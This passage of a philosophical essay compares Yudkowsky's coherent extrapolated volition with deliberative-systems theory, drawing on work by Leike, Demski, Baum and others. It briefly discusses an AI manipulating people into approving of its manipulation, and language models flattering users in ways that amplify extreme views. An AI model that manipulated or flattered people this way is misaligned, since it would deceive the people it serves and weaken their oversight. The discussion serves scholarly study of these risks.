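CEV would extrapolate everyone now alive, including the programmers, with equal weight. Yudkowsky proposes this partly for fairness and partly to avoid a fight over who controls the AI. He imagines terrorists who are building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them not to trust their present opinions and to include the whole world. He thinks they would give him the same advice, and he decides to follow it himself.

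His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, considers including other groups, such as other mammals, the dead, or all intelligent beings anywhere. He answers that the extrapolated wishes of living people will include counting animals if that is right, whereas putting animals in from the start would lock in a mistake if it is wrong. He does include young children and isolated tribes, although they cannot vote or object, because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind and because they will be present in the future.

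As Yudkowsky notices, this argument would also justify extrapolating only the project's own contributors and letting their reflective selves decide whether to include everybody else. His reply is largely political. Living people can protest or withdraw their support, and "everyone alive" is a simple line that people could agree on without negotiating. One reader of the page objected that the line is not so obvious, since others could argue for weighting people by their present influence or for including everyone who has ever lived. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The reader seems right that an agreement to avoid conflict has to offer something to the people most able to start one.

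### How the AI extrapolates

In the 2004 paper the AI asks what people would want under four conditions:

- They knew more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They thought faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but really hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by the wish once his hatred had faded, his volition does not include the killing.
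- They had "grown up farther together". The AI should not work out the person somebody would become "alone in a padded cell", so it has to model how people would influence one another.

The fourth condition, growing up together, is the closest CEV comes to deliberation. Yudkowsky's later account omits it and lists three directions in which to extrapolate an individual: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge and self-control.

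Yudkowsky also proposes three rough measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is high when the answer depends on chance, for example if a resident would come to oppose the smelter in about half of her plausible futures. Muddle is high when she contradicts herself and would complain whether the smelter stayed open or closed. Distance is high when it would be hard to explain her extrapolated wish to her as she is now, and low when she would readily agree with it.

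Yudkowsky thinks people who act for one another should not extrapolate far from each other's current wishes. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, because people extrapolate badly and like to run other people's lives "for their own good". He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, so most of the proposal depends on the AI being much better at extrapolating than any politician.

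### Coherence and divergence

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little muddle or spread in those wishes and no strong disagreement against them. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI should also need less agreement to avoid a narrow range of futures than to steer into one. For example, if our distant future selves would probably place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill everyone's life with them.

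The AI should leave matters alone where people's extrapolated wishes diverge. Arbital gives the example of a population that agrees it does not want a paperclip-making AI to destroy it but disagrees about pizza toppings. A good AI would prevent the destruction and let people choose their own toppings.

This works well for pizza, where people can go separate ways, but the smelter is harder. However long the residents reflected, they might agree that nobody should poison children and still disagree about whether 2,000 jobs justify some remaining risk. If the AI leaves the question alone, the plant stays open, which is what one side wanted. CEV would have settled a principle but left the decision to the council.

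Yudkowsky concludes that if extrapolated wishes diverge almost everywhere, the designers chose a silly way to extrapolate and should think again. But he warns that a project should not need a dozen tries, because the version that finally passed would probably still have flaws that were hidden. In particular, designers who reject every procedure that produces too little agreement will end up with one that produces agreement whether or not people would really agree.

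Letting strong wishes count for more protects minorities, but it also creates a danger that Thomas Cederborg pointed out. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", delegates for different moral views bargain with one another, and the original version measures each delegate's gains against a lottery in which any of them might become dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and the other 99 per cent agree on what a good future is. Give the good future a value of 1, an empty one 0 and hell −100. For someone in the majority, the lottery is worth

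0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than an empty future, so the majority would do better to give up the whole future in return for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added in 2023, writing that people who could miss a problem like this, possibly including himself, are not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Stopping, checking and acting

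CEV has no fixed stopping point, such as a thousand simulated years. Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating people to a medium distance and letting those extrapolated selves decide whether to go further. The AI should also stop when the result becomes too chaotic. It should then call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky intends CEV to be an "initial dynamic" that works out what code people would want to run next, not a process that outputs a permanent list of values for the AI to obey. The result might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. In a June 2004 message to a mailing list, he explained that the collective volition would itself make the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being an outside standard that the AI tries to satisfy.

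This role conflicts with his rules about coherence, as he noticed two days after first writing them down. If changing the rules requires a broad compromise, people must compromise even to remove that requirement, and the programmers' first draft becomes hard to replace. He therefore made the coherence rules optional, to be included only if they did not get in the way. This leaves open how to combine people's wishes in the most important decision, the choice of what replaces CEV.

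Yudkowsky is unsure whether anyone should review the answer before the AI acts on it. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by parts of life in 2000, including some of the improvements, and a veto would have let them prevent those improvements. But without a review, a programming error could ruin everything. His tentative solution is a Last Judge, a tolerant person who sees the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it.

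Arbital adds a more elaborate check in case 90 per cent of humanity turns out to be selfish even after reflection, and willing to keep artificial people as slaves. The AI first extrapolates everyone, then the project's contributors, whose reflective selves may only approve or reject the first result. If they reject it, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down. The check gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, so people count equally only if the contributors' reflective selves accept the outcome.

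### Why CEV is not for a first AI

Yudkowsky later recommended CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal. Under CEV, the AI would act on its own with no end point, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. CEV also refers to itself, since the AI must ask how people would want it to extrapolate them. Even a phrase like "know more" involves value judgments, so the AI would first have to learn to understand what people mean by their instructions.

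He thinks anyone would be unlikely to get all this right the first time, so the first advanced AI should perform some fairly simple task that removes the immediate danger. Rival groups could agree in advance to carry out CEV next. He compares these groups to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both could accept one that follows the experimental method.

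### Simulated deliberation

A more modest proposal would replace the ideal extrapolation with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described it as a concrete step towards CEV. *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) sets out four steps.

1. Researchers collect questions of value that chatbots already face, such as how to answer someone who asks about abortion.
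2. They pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions with help from an AI assistant, and record the discussions. Each participant writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. They train a language model to imitate how each participant deliberated, given that person's background.
4. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different backgrounds discuss it, and the system combines their conclusions.

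Leike's main reason for simulating minipublics is scale. A reasonably representative minipublic costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and chatbots raise millions of small questions about values. He imagines a button that lets a ChatGPT user object to an answer and start a simulated minipublic. The user could read the whole discussion or join it. He does not want simulations to replace real minipublics, and thinks people should always take part in important decisions.

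Leike considers combining the results through discussion until the participants compromise, ranked voting, or quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last. Real voters could buy and sell votes under quadratic voting, but a programmer can prevent simulated voters from doing so. He would rerun discussions with different participants to see how much the outcome changes, and compare some outcomes with those of real minipublics. He considers this comparison the most meaningful test and also the most expensive.

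The simulation differs from CEV most clearly in how it treats moral change. It represents the values people have now, so when people change their minds, researchers must record new discussions and retrain the model. Leike acknowledges that this limits moral progress to human speed. But anyone can check the result against living people, which is impossible for an extrapolation into the distant future. He also lists serious weaknesses: the people recorded in the second step have far more influence than everyone else, the model may reproduce stereotypes, and nobody is to blame when a decision goes wrong. In 2023 it was also technically difficult to simulate people who change their minds during a discussion, a considerable problem for simulating deliberation.

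### Legitimate deliberation

Yudkowsky's standard for extrapolation is what people would want if they thought longer and better. Abram Demski, an American AI alignment researcher, would instead ask which ways of reaching a conclusion deserve trust.

Demski begins with endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's judgment of a claim if, on learning that he puts its probability between, say, 60 and 70 per cent, she would put it there too. People often have reason to endorse their own later opinions, since they will know more by then. But nobody should trust an opinion formed while drunk, exhausted or manipulated. Demski uses "legitimacy" for the ideal that people should endorse, and he expects it to be as complicated as human values.

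An AI that trusted its own future beliefs without exception would shut down on Tuesday if people were going to conclude on Wednesday that it should have. This seems useful, but the AI might also manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, then count their approval as evidence that it had acted well. Demski would therefore train the AI to discount any belief it expects to reach by an illegitimate route.

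Demski doubts that anyone can write down a complete definition of legitimacy, so he proposes that people and AIs keep improving the standard together. His proposal therefore has no final output, whereas CEV might. It depends on an early, approximate standard leading to better ones, and missing even one method of manipulation could be catastrophic. One critic replied that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead them to end points that others would reject. Another thought legitimacy was already part of what "extrapolated" means in CEV. The second comment seems fair, but Yudkowsky says little about which influences on a simulated person would be improper, so Demski is filling a gap.

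### Deep democracy

The philosopher Tyler John proposed "deep democracy" in 2025, mainly as a different way to combine people's values. He wants a process that reflects everything each person values and how much they value it, without necessarily extrapolating those values first. Majority rule fails this test because 51 per cent of voters can leave the other 49 per cent with nothing. CEV also acts only where wishes cohere, whereas John wants even a value that few people share to keep some place in the future.

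He favours Nash bargaining. Everyone states how much they would gain from each option compared with a default outcome, and the process picks the option with the highest product of gains. A single gain near zero makes the whole product small, so the method avoids options that give anyone almost no gain. If 1 per cent of people want to reduce the suffering of wild animals and 49 per cent want to spread nature, a bargain might spread nature in forms that contain less suffering.

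The result depends heavily on the default. One critic showed this with an example of two parties. Measured from the present course of events, option A gives them gains of 2 and 10, and option B gives them 4 and 6. The products are 20 and 24, so B wins. If the default is instead the worst possible outcome, the first party's gains rise to 10,002 and 10,004 because it cares about suffering everywhere, while the second party's rise only to 12 and 8. The products are then 120,024 and 80,032, so A wins, although nobody's values have changed. John agreed that defaults are a problem and expected that a workable version would have to sacrifice something.

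He leaves the mechanism open. It could be a vote, bargaining between AIs that represent different people, or trade among people with roughly equal wealth, which would not be a single procedure. He also mentions choosing a dictator by lottery, since everyone would start with an equal chance of being chosen. Cederborg's arithmetic counts strongly against the lottery.

### The case for computing

Leike expects a simulated minipublic to take minutes or hours, while a real one takes weeks or months, although difficult questions might still need a lot of computing power. This speed matters if AI systems have to act on questions of value more often than any assembly could meet.

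CEV could also include everyone. Most people will never sit in a minipublic, and many lack the time or confidence to take part in politics. CEV would count a shy person as fully as a practised speaker, and would count people who have never heard of the question. People would have equal weight but not equal influence, because strongly held wishes count for more.

Many defects of actual politics would disappear, too. Nobody would need to relay reasons from a committee to a council, so no reasons would get lost, and donors could not buy more airtime for one side. The procedure could also correct for ignorance and self-deception, which still affect the result of a well-run election. Yudkowsky particularly wants to discover practices that seem normal now but that people would later regard as crimes, as they came to regard slavery.

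A procedure has these advantages only if it works as described. A language model is already fast, but it can represent a shy person only as well as it can predict her views from a few pages about people like her. Computing also removes politics only from running the procedure, since people with their own interests still have to design it.

### Manipulating what goes in

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, examines the choices designers make when they base an AI's values on those of society. His paper *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) discusses CEV along with other proposals of this kind. Designers must decide who counts (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement) and how to combine the answers (aggregation). They cannot settle these questions by asking what society values,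 because the answer depends on these decisions.

Designers can therefore bias the result in ways that are hard to detect. They could grant standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or combine answers in a way that favours their own side, as politicians do when they gerrymander electoral districts. Baum adds that several choices are ethically defensible, so a designer could work out which one produces the outcome he wants and defend it on principle. Outsiders could also hack the system or deceive the people who build it.

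Yudkowsky hopes that a reasonable starting point will correct itself, since the extrapolated people can rewrite the procedure. But he concedes that different starting points may lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He would accept this as long as each end point was a good place to live. That does little to reassure anyone who suspects that a designer chose the starting point to get a particular result.

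People can also manipulate an honestly designed system by changing the population it measures. In Baum's most alarming case, one country builds an AI that will follow the values of everyone alive, while another spends its money on weapons. The second country could kill the first one's people, and the AI would then follow the survivors' values. Baum thinks such an attack is conceivable only if the AI would be extremely powerful, and the attacker might miscalculate and cause a nuclear winter that harms everyone. Past genocide also affects the result, because it has left fewer Indigenous people to count, and according to Baum they tend to place more moral value on non-human nature and future generations. If AI systems ever gain standing, someone could outvote humanity by copying software.

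Self-interested voters can misstate what they want, and in the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voting method removes the incentive to do so under common conditions. This is a problem for deep democracy if people report their own ratings, and for Leike's proposal, because its participants describe their own backgrounds. CEV would be less affected, because Yudkowsky imagines an AI that reads people's minds and doesn't have to rely on what they say.

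Extrapolation might also undo some propaganda, since a person who knew more would see through it. It offers less protection when a government spends decades forcing a minority to assimilate, because the AI would start from values the government had already changed. Baum considers some influences on values good, such as teaching ethics. Designers need a standard from outside the procedure to tell good influences from bad. If the only requirement is that the system correctly count everyone alive at the time, killing people before the count does not violate it, since the dead have no standing.

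## Distributed and computed reflection compared

Designers would probably look to public argument for a standard to separate honest influences on people's values from dishonest ones, but propaganda, money and habit distort public argument too. Neither a deliberative system nor a computation can certify its own results, so a comparison has to cover how each goes wrong and who would notice.

The 2012 essay does not discuss AI, and Yudkowsky's paper on CEV is eight years older, so the comparisons of error, control and ending are inferences from what each side wrote about its own proposal. Other authors have directly compared human politics with computed alternatives, mostly on inclusion, authorship and the abilities citizens gain by taking part.

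### Error

A deliberative system has redundant parts, so it can keep working if one fails. The 2012 essay in Parkinson and Mansbridge's book gives the example of experts who are too attached to one idea of a disease or a risk. Citizens' organisations or journalists can tell them about experiences and causes they have overlooked.

How much this helps depends on whether the parts fail separately. Suppose the smelter city has five forums, each with a 20 per cent chance of accepting a false claim about the smoke, and the city acts on the claim only if at least three accept it. If the forums err independently, the chance of this is

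10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6 per cent. Now suppose that one time in ten, a publicity campaign or a panic carries all five forums at once. The chance rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.058, or about 15 per cent. Adding more forums could not bring it below the 10 per cent that comes from the shared cause.

On one question, a single procedure with a 6 per cent chance of a serious flaw would do as well as the five independent forums. The difference appears over many questions. In the extreme case, where a flaw spoils every answer, both would make about six mistakes on average over 100 questions. But the forums' mistakes would be scattered, so they would have only about one chance in 400 of making none, while the procedure would have a 94 per cent chance of getting everything right and a 6 per cent chance of getting everything wrong.

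Which pattern is worse depends on how much harm a mistake does. A city can probably survive six bad decisions and correct them later, but not a hundred at once, so it should prefer scattered mistakes. If any single mistake would be fatal, the procedure is much safer, because the forums are almost certain to make one. People who worry about superintelligence may reasonably think that a single mistake on some questions would be fatal.

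Defenders of computation can also say that designers can inspect a procedure, change one input and run it again. Nobody can rerun the Supreme Court's 1944 case with the Ringle Report in front of the judges. It took decades to discover that they never saw it, while an auditor with complete records of a computation might have found a similar omission in an afternoon.

Rerunning Leike's simulated minipublic will show whether its answer changes with its members, but if the language model has learned a stereotype about people in the polluted district, the stereotype will return in every run. To find it, designers have to ask living residents what they think. An audit therefore also depends on people outside the procedure who can judge its answers. Designers can consult such people about Leike's proposal, which represents people's present values, but not about an extrapolation into the distant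 future.

### Control

The smelter's owner would have to spend money in many forums to sway a city, and people with other interests can spend money too. To bias a computation, he might need to influence only the few people who write it, and one of them could skew the result by changing how the program weighs wages against children's health.

A defender can reply that a program's rules are easier to inspect than a newspaper's loyalties. The council could publish the weights and invite the owner, the residents and their experts to test them, while no document records how often an editor has dropped a story to please the owner. This reply is good for rules that people can read, but weaker for a language model, because its designers cannot point to a line that states how it treats the poor district.

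Publishing the rules also starts an argument about them, and the owner can pay to influence it. The owner benefits more from winning that argument than from winning one about the smelter, because the rules will affect every later answer.

People can have good grounds to trust a body whose reasoning they cannot assess. According to the 2012 essay, the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly gave voters such grounds because its organisers screened out anyone with a material or pressure-group interest in the choice of electoral system, its members received balanced materials, and its sponsor was non-partisan. Similar rules could apply to the people who specify a computation. But the assembly's proposal also went to a referendum, so voters who still distrusted it could reject it.

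### Inclusion

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position* that a citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members, and that working parents, shift workers and people still learning the language tend to be missing from town halls. A computation could include all of these people.

It might count them wrongly, though. Suppose the smelter city has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 live in the polluted district. In the district 190 want the smelter to close, and elsewhere 320 of the other 800 do, so 51 per cent of the city is in favour. A program that assumes people in the district think more like everyone else than they do might credit only 140 of them with wanting closure. It would then wrongly report that only 46 per cent of the city was in favour, which is short of a majority.

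A referendum could fail in the same way. If 600 people vote elsewhere in the city but only 100 in the district, and the voters are typical of their neighbours, 335 of 700 vote for closure, or 48 per cent. Both methods fail the same people, but after the referendum anyone can see that half the district did not vote, and campaigners know where to canvass next time. The program reports a view for all 1,000 residents, so its result gives no sign that anything is missing.

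Present language models face this danger. Enríquez and colleagues cite research that found biases towards Western cultural values, and warn that minority views are scarce both in the text that models learn from and in the summaries they write. A designer could detect the error in the example by interviewing a hundred people in the district, because about 95 would want closure when the program expected 70.

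This check works only for what people think now. If a resident objects to a computed account of what she would think after reflection, the designer can answer that she has not reflected enough. Yudkowsky would trust a superintelligence, but not a politician, to make such a claim. Even then, the resident could not tell a correct extrapolation from a mistaken one.

In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman considers a simpler way to include everyone, which the writer Jamie Susskind calls data democracy. A government would learn what citizens want from their purchases, searches and travel instead of from votes. Lechterman objects that such data may record people's vices better than their values, since someone who spends half the night on social media may wish she did not. He also asks whether the government should give equal weight to wishes that come from ignorance or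 hatred. CEV addresses both points, because the AI is supposed to extrapolate people as they wish they were. Lechterman's other objection is harder for CEV to address. Many democratic theorists think that people develop their preferences partly by exchanging reasons in public, so a system that only collects preferences offers no substitute for that exchange.

### Ending

A deliberative system never finishes its work. If a council votes to keep a smelter open, residents can start collecting signatures against the decision the next morning. The drawback is that the smoke continues while people argue, and those who benefit from the status quo can often win by prolonging the discussion. A computation, by contrast, can deliver an answer when someone needs one.

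The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Votes also end discussions in a deliberative system, and a decision to demolish the plant is hard to reverse. CEV might produce a better procedure instead of a final list of values, and Leike would retrain his model as people changed their minds.

The remaining difference is who can reopen a question. Residents can campaign against the council's decision, challenge it in court or vote the councillors out, all without the council's permission. Under CEV, people's extrapolated selves would decide whether to extrapolate further, and living people who disliked the result would have no comparable power. A designer could give them some, for example by letting the output expire after ten years unless voters renewed it. Living people would then make the final decision, and the computation would be one forum in a larger deliberative system.

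### Dialogue and one reasoner

In 1995, Habermas and Rawls debated in *The Journal of Philosophy* whether one person can work out what everyone would agree to. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles of justice without knowing their own class, talents or religion. Since nothing then distinguishes them, they all reason alike, and one person's reasoning can stand for everyone's.

Habermas thought each person had to be present because others are likely to distort her interests if she is not there to state them. But she may also misunderstand her own interests, and other people's questions may show her this. A mother in the polluted district knows better than any expert what it is like to keep her children indoors. She may still believe that only closing the plant would help, until a worker asks her about filters.

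Neither man was writing about AI, but the objection applies to it too. CEV avoids the simplest form of the objection because the AI must model many different people and how they would influence one another. An AI that modelled the mother and the worker together might find their shared distrust of the owner and the idea of a public buyout. Still, one reasoner would supply both sides of the conversation, and the modelled mother and worker could not tell it where it had got the real ones wrong.

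How serious this is depends on how detailed the simulation is. A rough one, produced by a language model from a page or two about each person, may miss reasons that real people would discover. A simulation detailed enough to capture all those reasons may have to contain something very like real people. Some participants in online debates about AI alignment argue that even a superintelligence could not predict the results of a long life of reflection without, in effect, simulating that life in full. If so, the computation might matter morally as much as a person's life does.

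The simulation would also have to include other people, since most of us would want company while we reflected. Its designers would then be running a simulated society and would need to decide how its members should argue, whom they should trust and how they should settle disagreements. Theorists of deliberative systems ask the same questions about real societies, and computed reflection on this scale would not remove the need to answer them.

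The same people argue that nobody else has the authority to define the process that determines a person's values. If she would choose to find out what she wants by living and talking, a computation that skipped this would not give her preference. One answer is that an AI that followed people's wishes would let them find out what they want in that way. That seems right, but then CEV would protect people's deliberation rather than replace it.

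Defenders of computed reflection could adapt Rawls's reply to Habermas. Rawls replied that citizens were to discuss his thought experiment and judge it together, so no single reasoner had the final say. An AI could likewise offer its results to living people as a proposal with reasons attached. People would lose little by reading the proposal, provided they could still reject it.

### If only the function matters

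Systems theorists have particular trouble objecting to computed reflection, because many of them judge a system by what it achieves.

1. A deliberative system is as good as its performance of the three functions, which are informed decisions, mutual respect and inclusion on equal terms.
2. A practice can serve these functions without being deliberative itself.
3. A computer could serve them at least as well as a society does.
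4. So a society would lose nothing by giving the work to a computer.

Systems theorists cannot easily deny that undeliberative practices can serve deliberative functions, because their defence of heckling and protest depends on it. They also approve of some citizens thinking on behalf of others, since the 2012 essay treats minipublics as "trusted proxies" for the rest of the public. If 100 strangers may study electoral reform for a voter, it is not obvious why a good model of that voter may not. Owen and Smith raise the problem of functional equivalence for a system in which politicians deliberate and citizens only vote, and applying it to computers is an inference from their argument. On their description, a theorist like Goodin would accept any *democratic* method that worked as well. He could therefore exclude the computer as undemocratic, but he would have to explain what makes a method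 democratic beyond counting everyone equally.

#### Reading the functions closely

A theorist could answer that the functions refer to citizens. The epistemic function covers people's opinions as well as the final decision, so a city where a computer decided wisely but nobody understood the issue would be only a partial success. The ethical function is mutual respect among citizens, and in explaining it the 2012 essay cites Gutmann and Thompson's idea that citizens are agents who take part in governing, "directly or through their representatives", and not passive subjects. A computed model of a resident might count as her representative, but CEV gives her no way to question it or vote against it, as she usually can with a human representative.

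This is a fair reading of the essay, and it blocks the claim that a computer working alone could perform all three functions. The drawback is that many existing democracies would do badly on the same test.

#### Results, equality and authorship

Another option is to deny that a computer will ever do the work well. That may be true for a long time, but the objection then depends on the state of technology. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", a system that has read everything in digital form and rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good. He argues that if democracy is valuable only for its results, and such a system reliably produced better ones, people would have a moral obligation to let it rule.

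He thinks the argument from equality may also fail. Its proponents say that unequal political power marks some people as wiser or worthier than others. But the algocrat would not live among us or enjoy the privileges of rank, so its superiority need not make any citizen inferior to another. This assumes that there is no group of people behind the machine, but people who live among us would have to build, maintain and protect it.

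Lechterman finds more promise in authorship. Some philosophers value democracy because it lets people see their society as something they have made. On this view, people ruled by an algocrat would reasonably feel alienated, even if its policies served their interests. Lechterman admits that it is unclear how much weight this argument has, since many people might give up authorship for a great reduction in injustice. He cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in Spain, in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. People who are tired of politicians may not want an algocrat, but the answers suggest that losing authorship would not trouble everybody.

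CEV is less alien than an algocrat because it starts from people's own wishes. But if a resident's extrapolated wishes differ greatly from her present ones, the result may be as foreign to her as a stranger's order.

#### What citizens learn by taking part

Systems theorists' strongest answer concerns what deliberation does to those who take part. Owen and Smith describe the deliberative stance as fragile and say that people have to practise it. In everyday life, people have fewer rules and rituals to help them do so than members of a formal body have. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea for citizens' assemblies in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, published by DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes such assemblies. They argue that assemblies are more than "decision-making machines" valued only for their final recommendations, because participants also exercise abilities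 that weaken without use. These include examining one's own values, weighing evidence, listening and giving reasons, tolerating conflict, reaching a shared judgment, imagining alternatives, and guiding a small group's discussion.

Nobody can acquire these abilities through a proxy, just as a runner can't get fit by watching a simulation of herself run. A functionalist can therefore accept the point without giving up functionalism. A deliberative system produces capable citizens, and a computer that deliberated in their place would not.

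But it is not obvious why citizens would still need these abilities if a computer made the decisions well. Machines took over much heavy labour, and people who want strong muscles now go to gyms. Perhaps citizens could likewise practise deliberation in schools and debating clubs while a computer settled policy. Chwalisz and colleagues hypothesise that processes that strengthen participants' abilities also lead to better decisions.

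A better reason for residents to keep deliberating is that someone has to notice if the computer starts to decide badly. After twenty years without arguing about the smelter, residents would find it hard to tell a wise answer from a subtly corrupt one, and would be out of practice at organising against it. The gym comparison fails here, because a person who has lost her strength can still see that a crane has dropped its load. This argument holds unless the computer is infallible or other computers can be trusted to do all the checking.

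Assemblies alone cannot produce enough capable citizens. Chwalisz and colleagues count more than 1,000 assemblies and juries worldwide, and even at 200 members each, 1,000 of them would have trained only 200,000 people. If the argument from capacities is right, most people must get their practice at work, at school, in associations and in everyday talk. That would suit the systemic approach better than one centred on assemblies.

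### Computation as one part of a system

The choice between a society and a computer is partly artificial, because a society can use computers while it deliberates. Enríquez and colleagues defend this position, drawing on Mansbridge's systemic approach. They want AI to help people reflect before they post, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate discussions far too large for human moderators, so that each extra participant would add little cost. They would keep language models "at arm's length" from formal decisions and use them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and form opinions.

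Their principle is that AI should augment citizens' judgment, not replace it. Chwalisz and colleagues make almost the same distinction. Following the scientist David Krakauer, they call a use of AI complementary if it strengthens people's abilities and competitive if it replaces those abilities. For example, people who learn arithmetic on an abacus may get better at doing sums in their heads, while people who always use a calculator may get worse.

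The two papers agree on the principle but draw the line in different places.

| Task | Enríquez and colleagues | Chwalisz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | AI can cluster and summarise thousands of comments, in place of teams of facilitators | competitive if a group simply receives the summary as "what you said"; complementary if a facilitator checks it and the group revises it |
| Moderating | AI can check civility and protect equal participation | competitive if AI decides who speaks and when; complementary if it privately advises new facilitators |
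| Harsh language | AI can flag offensive wording and suggest alternatives | tools that smooth harsh language are competitive, because people need practice in tolerating conflict |

Much of the difference probably comes from scale. Chwalisz and colleagues are thinking mainly of assemblies, where a person can write the summary and run the discussion. Enríquez and colleagues are thinking of platforms with tens of thousands of simultaneous users, where the alternative to an AI moderator may be no moderator. Both papers could be right about their own cases. Classifying a tool as augmenting or substituting therefore requires knowing what people would do without it.

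Keeping AI out of formal decisions is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A model that summarises the residents' complaints for the council has no vote, but its summary can determine which complaints the councillors hear about.

#### The five defects

The 2012 essay's list of systemic defects gives a more exact way to look for problems, although the essay does not apply it to AI. Tight coupling is the most worrying defect. If the council, the assembly and the newspapers all rely on the same model, one mistake by the model reaches every forum at once, like the publicity campaign in the earlier calculation. Using models from several companies would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and models trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes.

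If the model slightly favours the views of people who write a great deal online, that group gains a small advantage in many forums, and residents may not see the connection. Enríquez and colleagues mention correlation neglect, the tendency to treat related sources as independent, which also makes social domination hard to notice.

Whoever owns the model has a different kind of power. A company or government could, overnight, change how the model summarises complaints, and the forums that depend on it might not find out. This power could become institutional domination. Chwalisz and colleagues therefore want public investment in digital infrastructure and in AI that communities help to run. Public ownership would reduce a company's power but might increase a government's, so the smelter city would still need some forums that can work without the model.

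AI could reduce decoupling or make it worse. Translation and summaries could carry reasons between people who now never hear one another. But officials may find it easier to ignore 5,000 letters once they have a one-page summary, especially if it gives the number of people who objected and leaves out their reasons.

The effect on entrenched partisanship is uncertain too. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and Enríquez and colleagues warn that this sycophancy can amplify extreme views. They also cite evidence that partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and that correcting this mistake increases support for democratic norms. An AI that gave people an accurate picture of their opponents might therefore help, but one that a company had trained to please its users would be unlikely to correct them.

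#### Displacement

The hardest problem for the middle position may be that one useful forum can displace another. A council that has bought software to summarise its assembly's discussions will eventually ask whether it needs the assembly, since the software can also simulate one far more cheaply. Each step may look like a sensible saving, and the principle of augmentation does not specify who may refuse a step.

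The argument from capacities suggests testing whether the city could switch off the software and still hold a good assembly the following month, with residents who know how to run a discussion and officials who have read the complaints. If it could not, then regardless of what the council called the software, it would have become a substitute.

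## Evidence from real deliberative systems

Researchers can't remove one part of a country's politics to see how well the rest works without it, so they have followed single decisions through several forums, or measured the quality of discussion in different places and compared the results. Mansbridge and her co-authors took the main cases in their 2012 essay from studies of single decisions. These cases give some support to the claim that one forum can make up for the defects of another, but the essay leaves out facts that complicate the claim.

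### Citizens' juries in the British health service

John Parkinson studied public involvement in British health policy for a book published in 2006. In his chapter of Parkinson and Mansbridge, he explains that the government took up minipublics eagerly in the mid- to late 1990s because they seemed to offer officials a competent and disinterested public voice instead of an ill-informed or partisan one.

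The citizens' juries did fairly well when judged alone. Parkinson also looked at the people and groups around them, including health professionals, unions, activists, administrators and charities. He found that the juries partly displaced existing advocacy groups, which then had less influence on public debate. But they also gave the wider debate a "focal point" around which other people could organise their own discussion.

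Parkinson later suggested that this displacement happens because officials judge a contribution partly by how much they trust the motives and competence of the people behind it. They tend to rank unmanaged public talk near the bottom, followed in ascending order by qualitative research, opinion surveys and minipublics. Officials may therefore believe a few strangers who have studied a subject for several days more readily than a patients' group that has spent years earning their trust. The strangers may deserve to be believed, but weighting people's opinions by the method that collected them conflicts with the requirement that a system include people on equal terms. Officials might rank a computed account of public opinion even higher than a minipublic.

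Parkinson describes how organised interests can resist a minipublic by putting forward opposing views, questioning its motives and competence, or lobbying through channels closed to others. A senior policy adviser in the British government told him that minipublics were "quaint, think-tanky experiments". Minipublics are therefore safest from attack on issues that few people care about, where their reports also attract the least attention.

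Officials mostly used the juries at the lower levels of the health service, where they had more need to show that their decisions were legitimate. A jury could improve a local choice while people elsewhere made the larger decisions that constrained it.

The size of the displacement is unclear, since the 2012 paper reports only that it happened "to some degree". An assessor would also want to know whether the groups that lost influence spoke for neglected patients or for a profession protecting its income.

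### A hospital in Chicago

In 1955 Cook County Hospital in Chicago had about 3,400 beds and too many patients. It could expand its main site on the West Side or build a branch elsewhere. According to the 2012 essay, which relies on a study by the political scientist Edward Banfield, experts weighed factors including parking, the cost of keeping advanced equipment in one place, and the distance that poorly served patients had to travel. They chose a branch. Spokespeople for Black Chicagoans then raised an objection the experts had never considered. They said the county hospital was racially integrated, so a branch in the chosen area would undermine a planned campaign to force private hospitals there to integrate.

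People outside the expert forum raised an objection that the experts had missed. This counts as a repair only if the objection also affected the decision, and the co-authors do not say whether it did.

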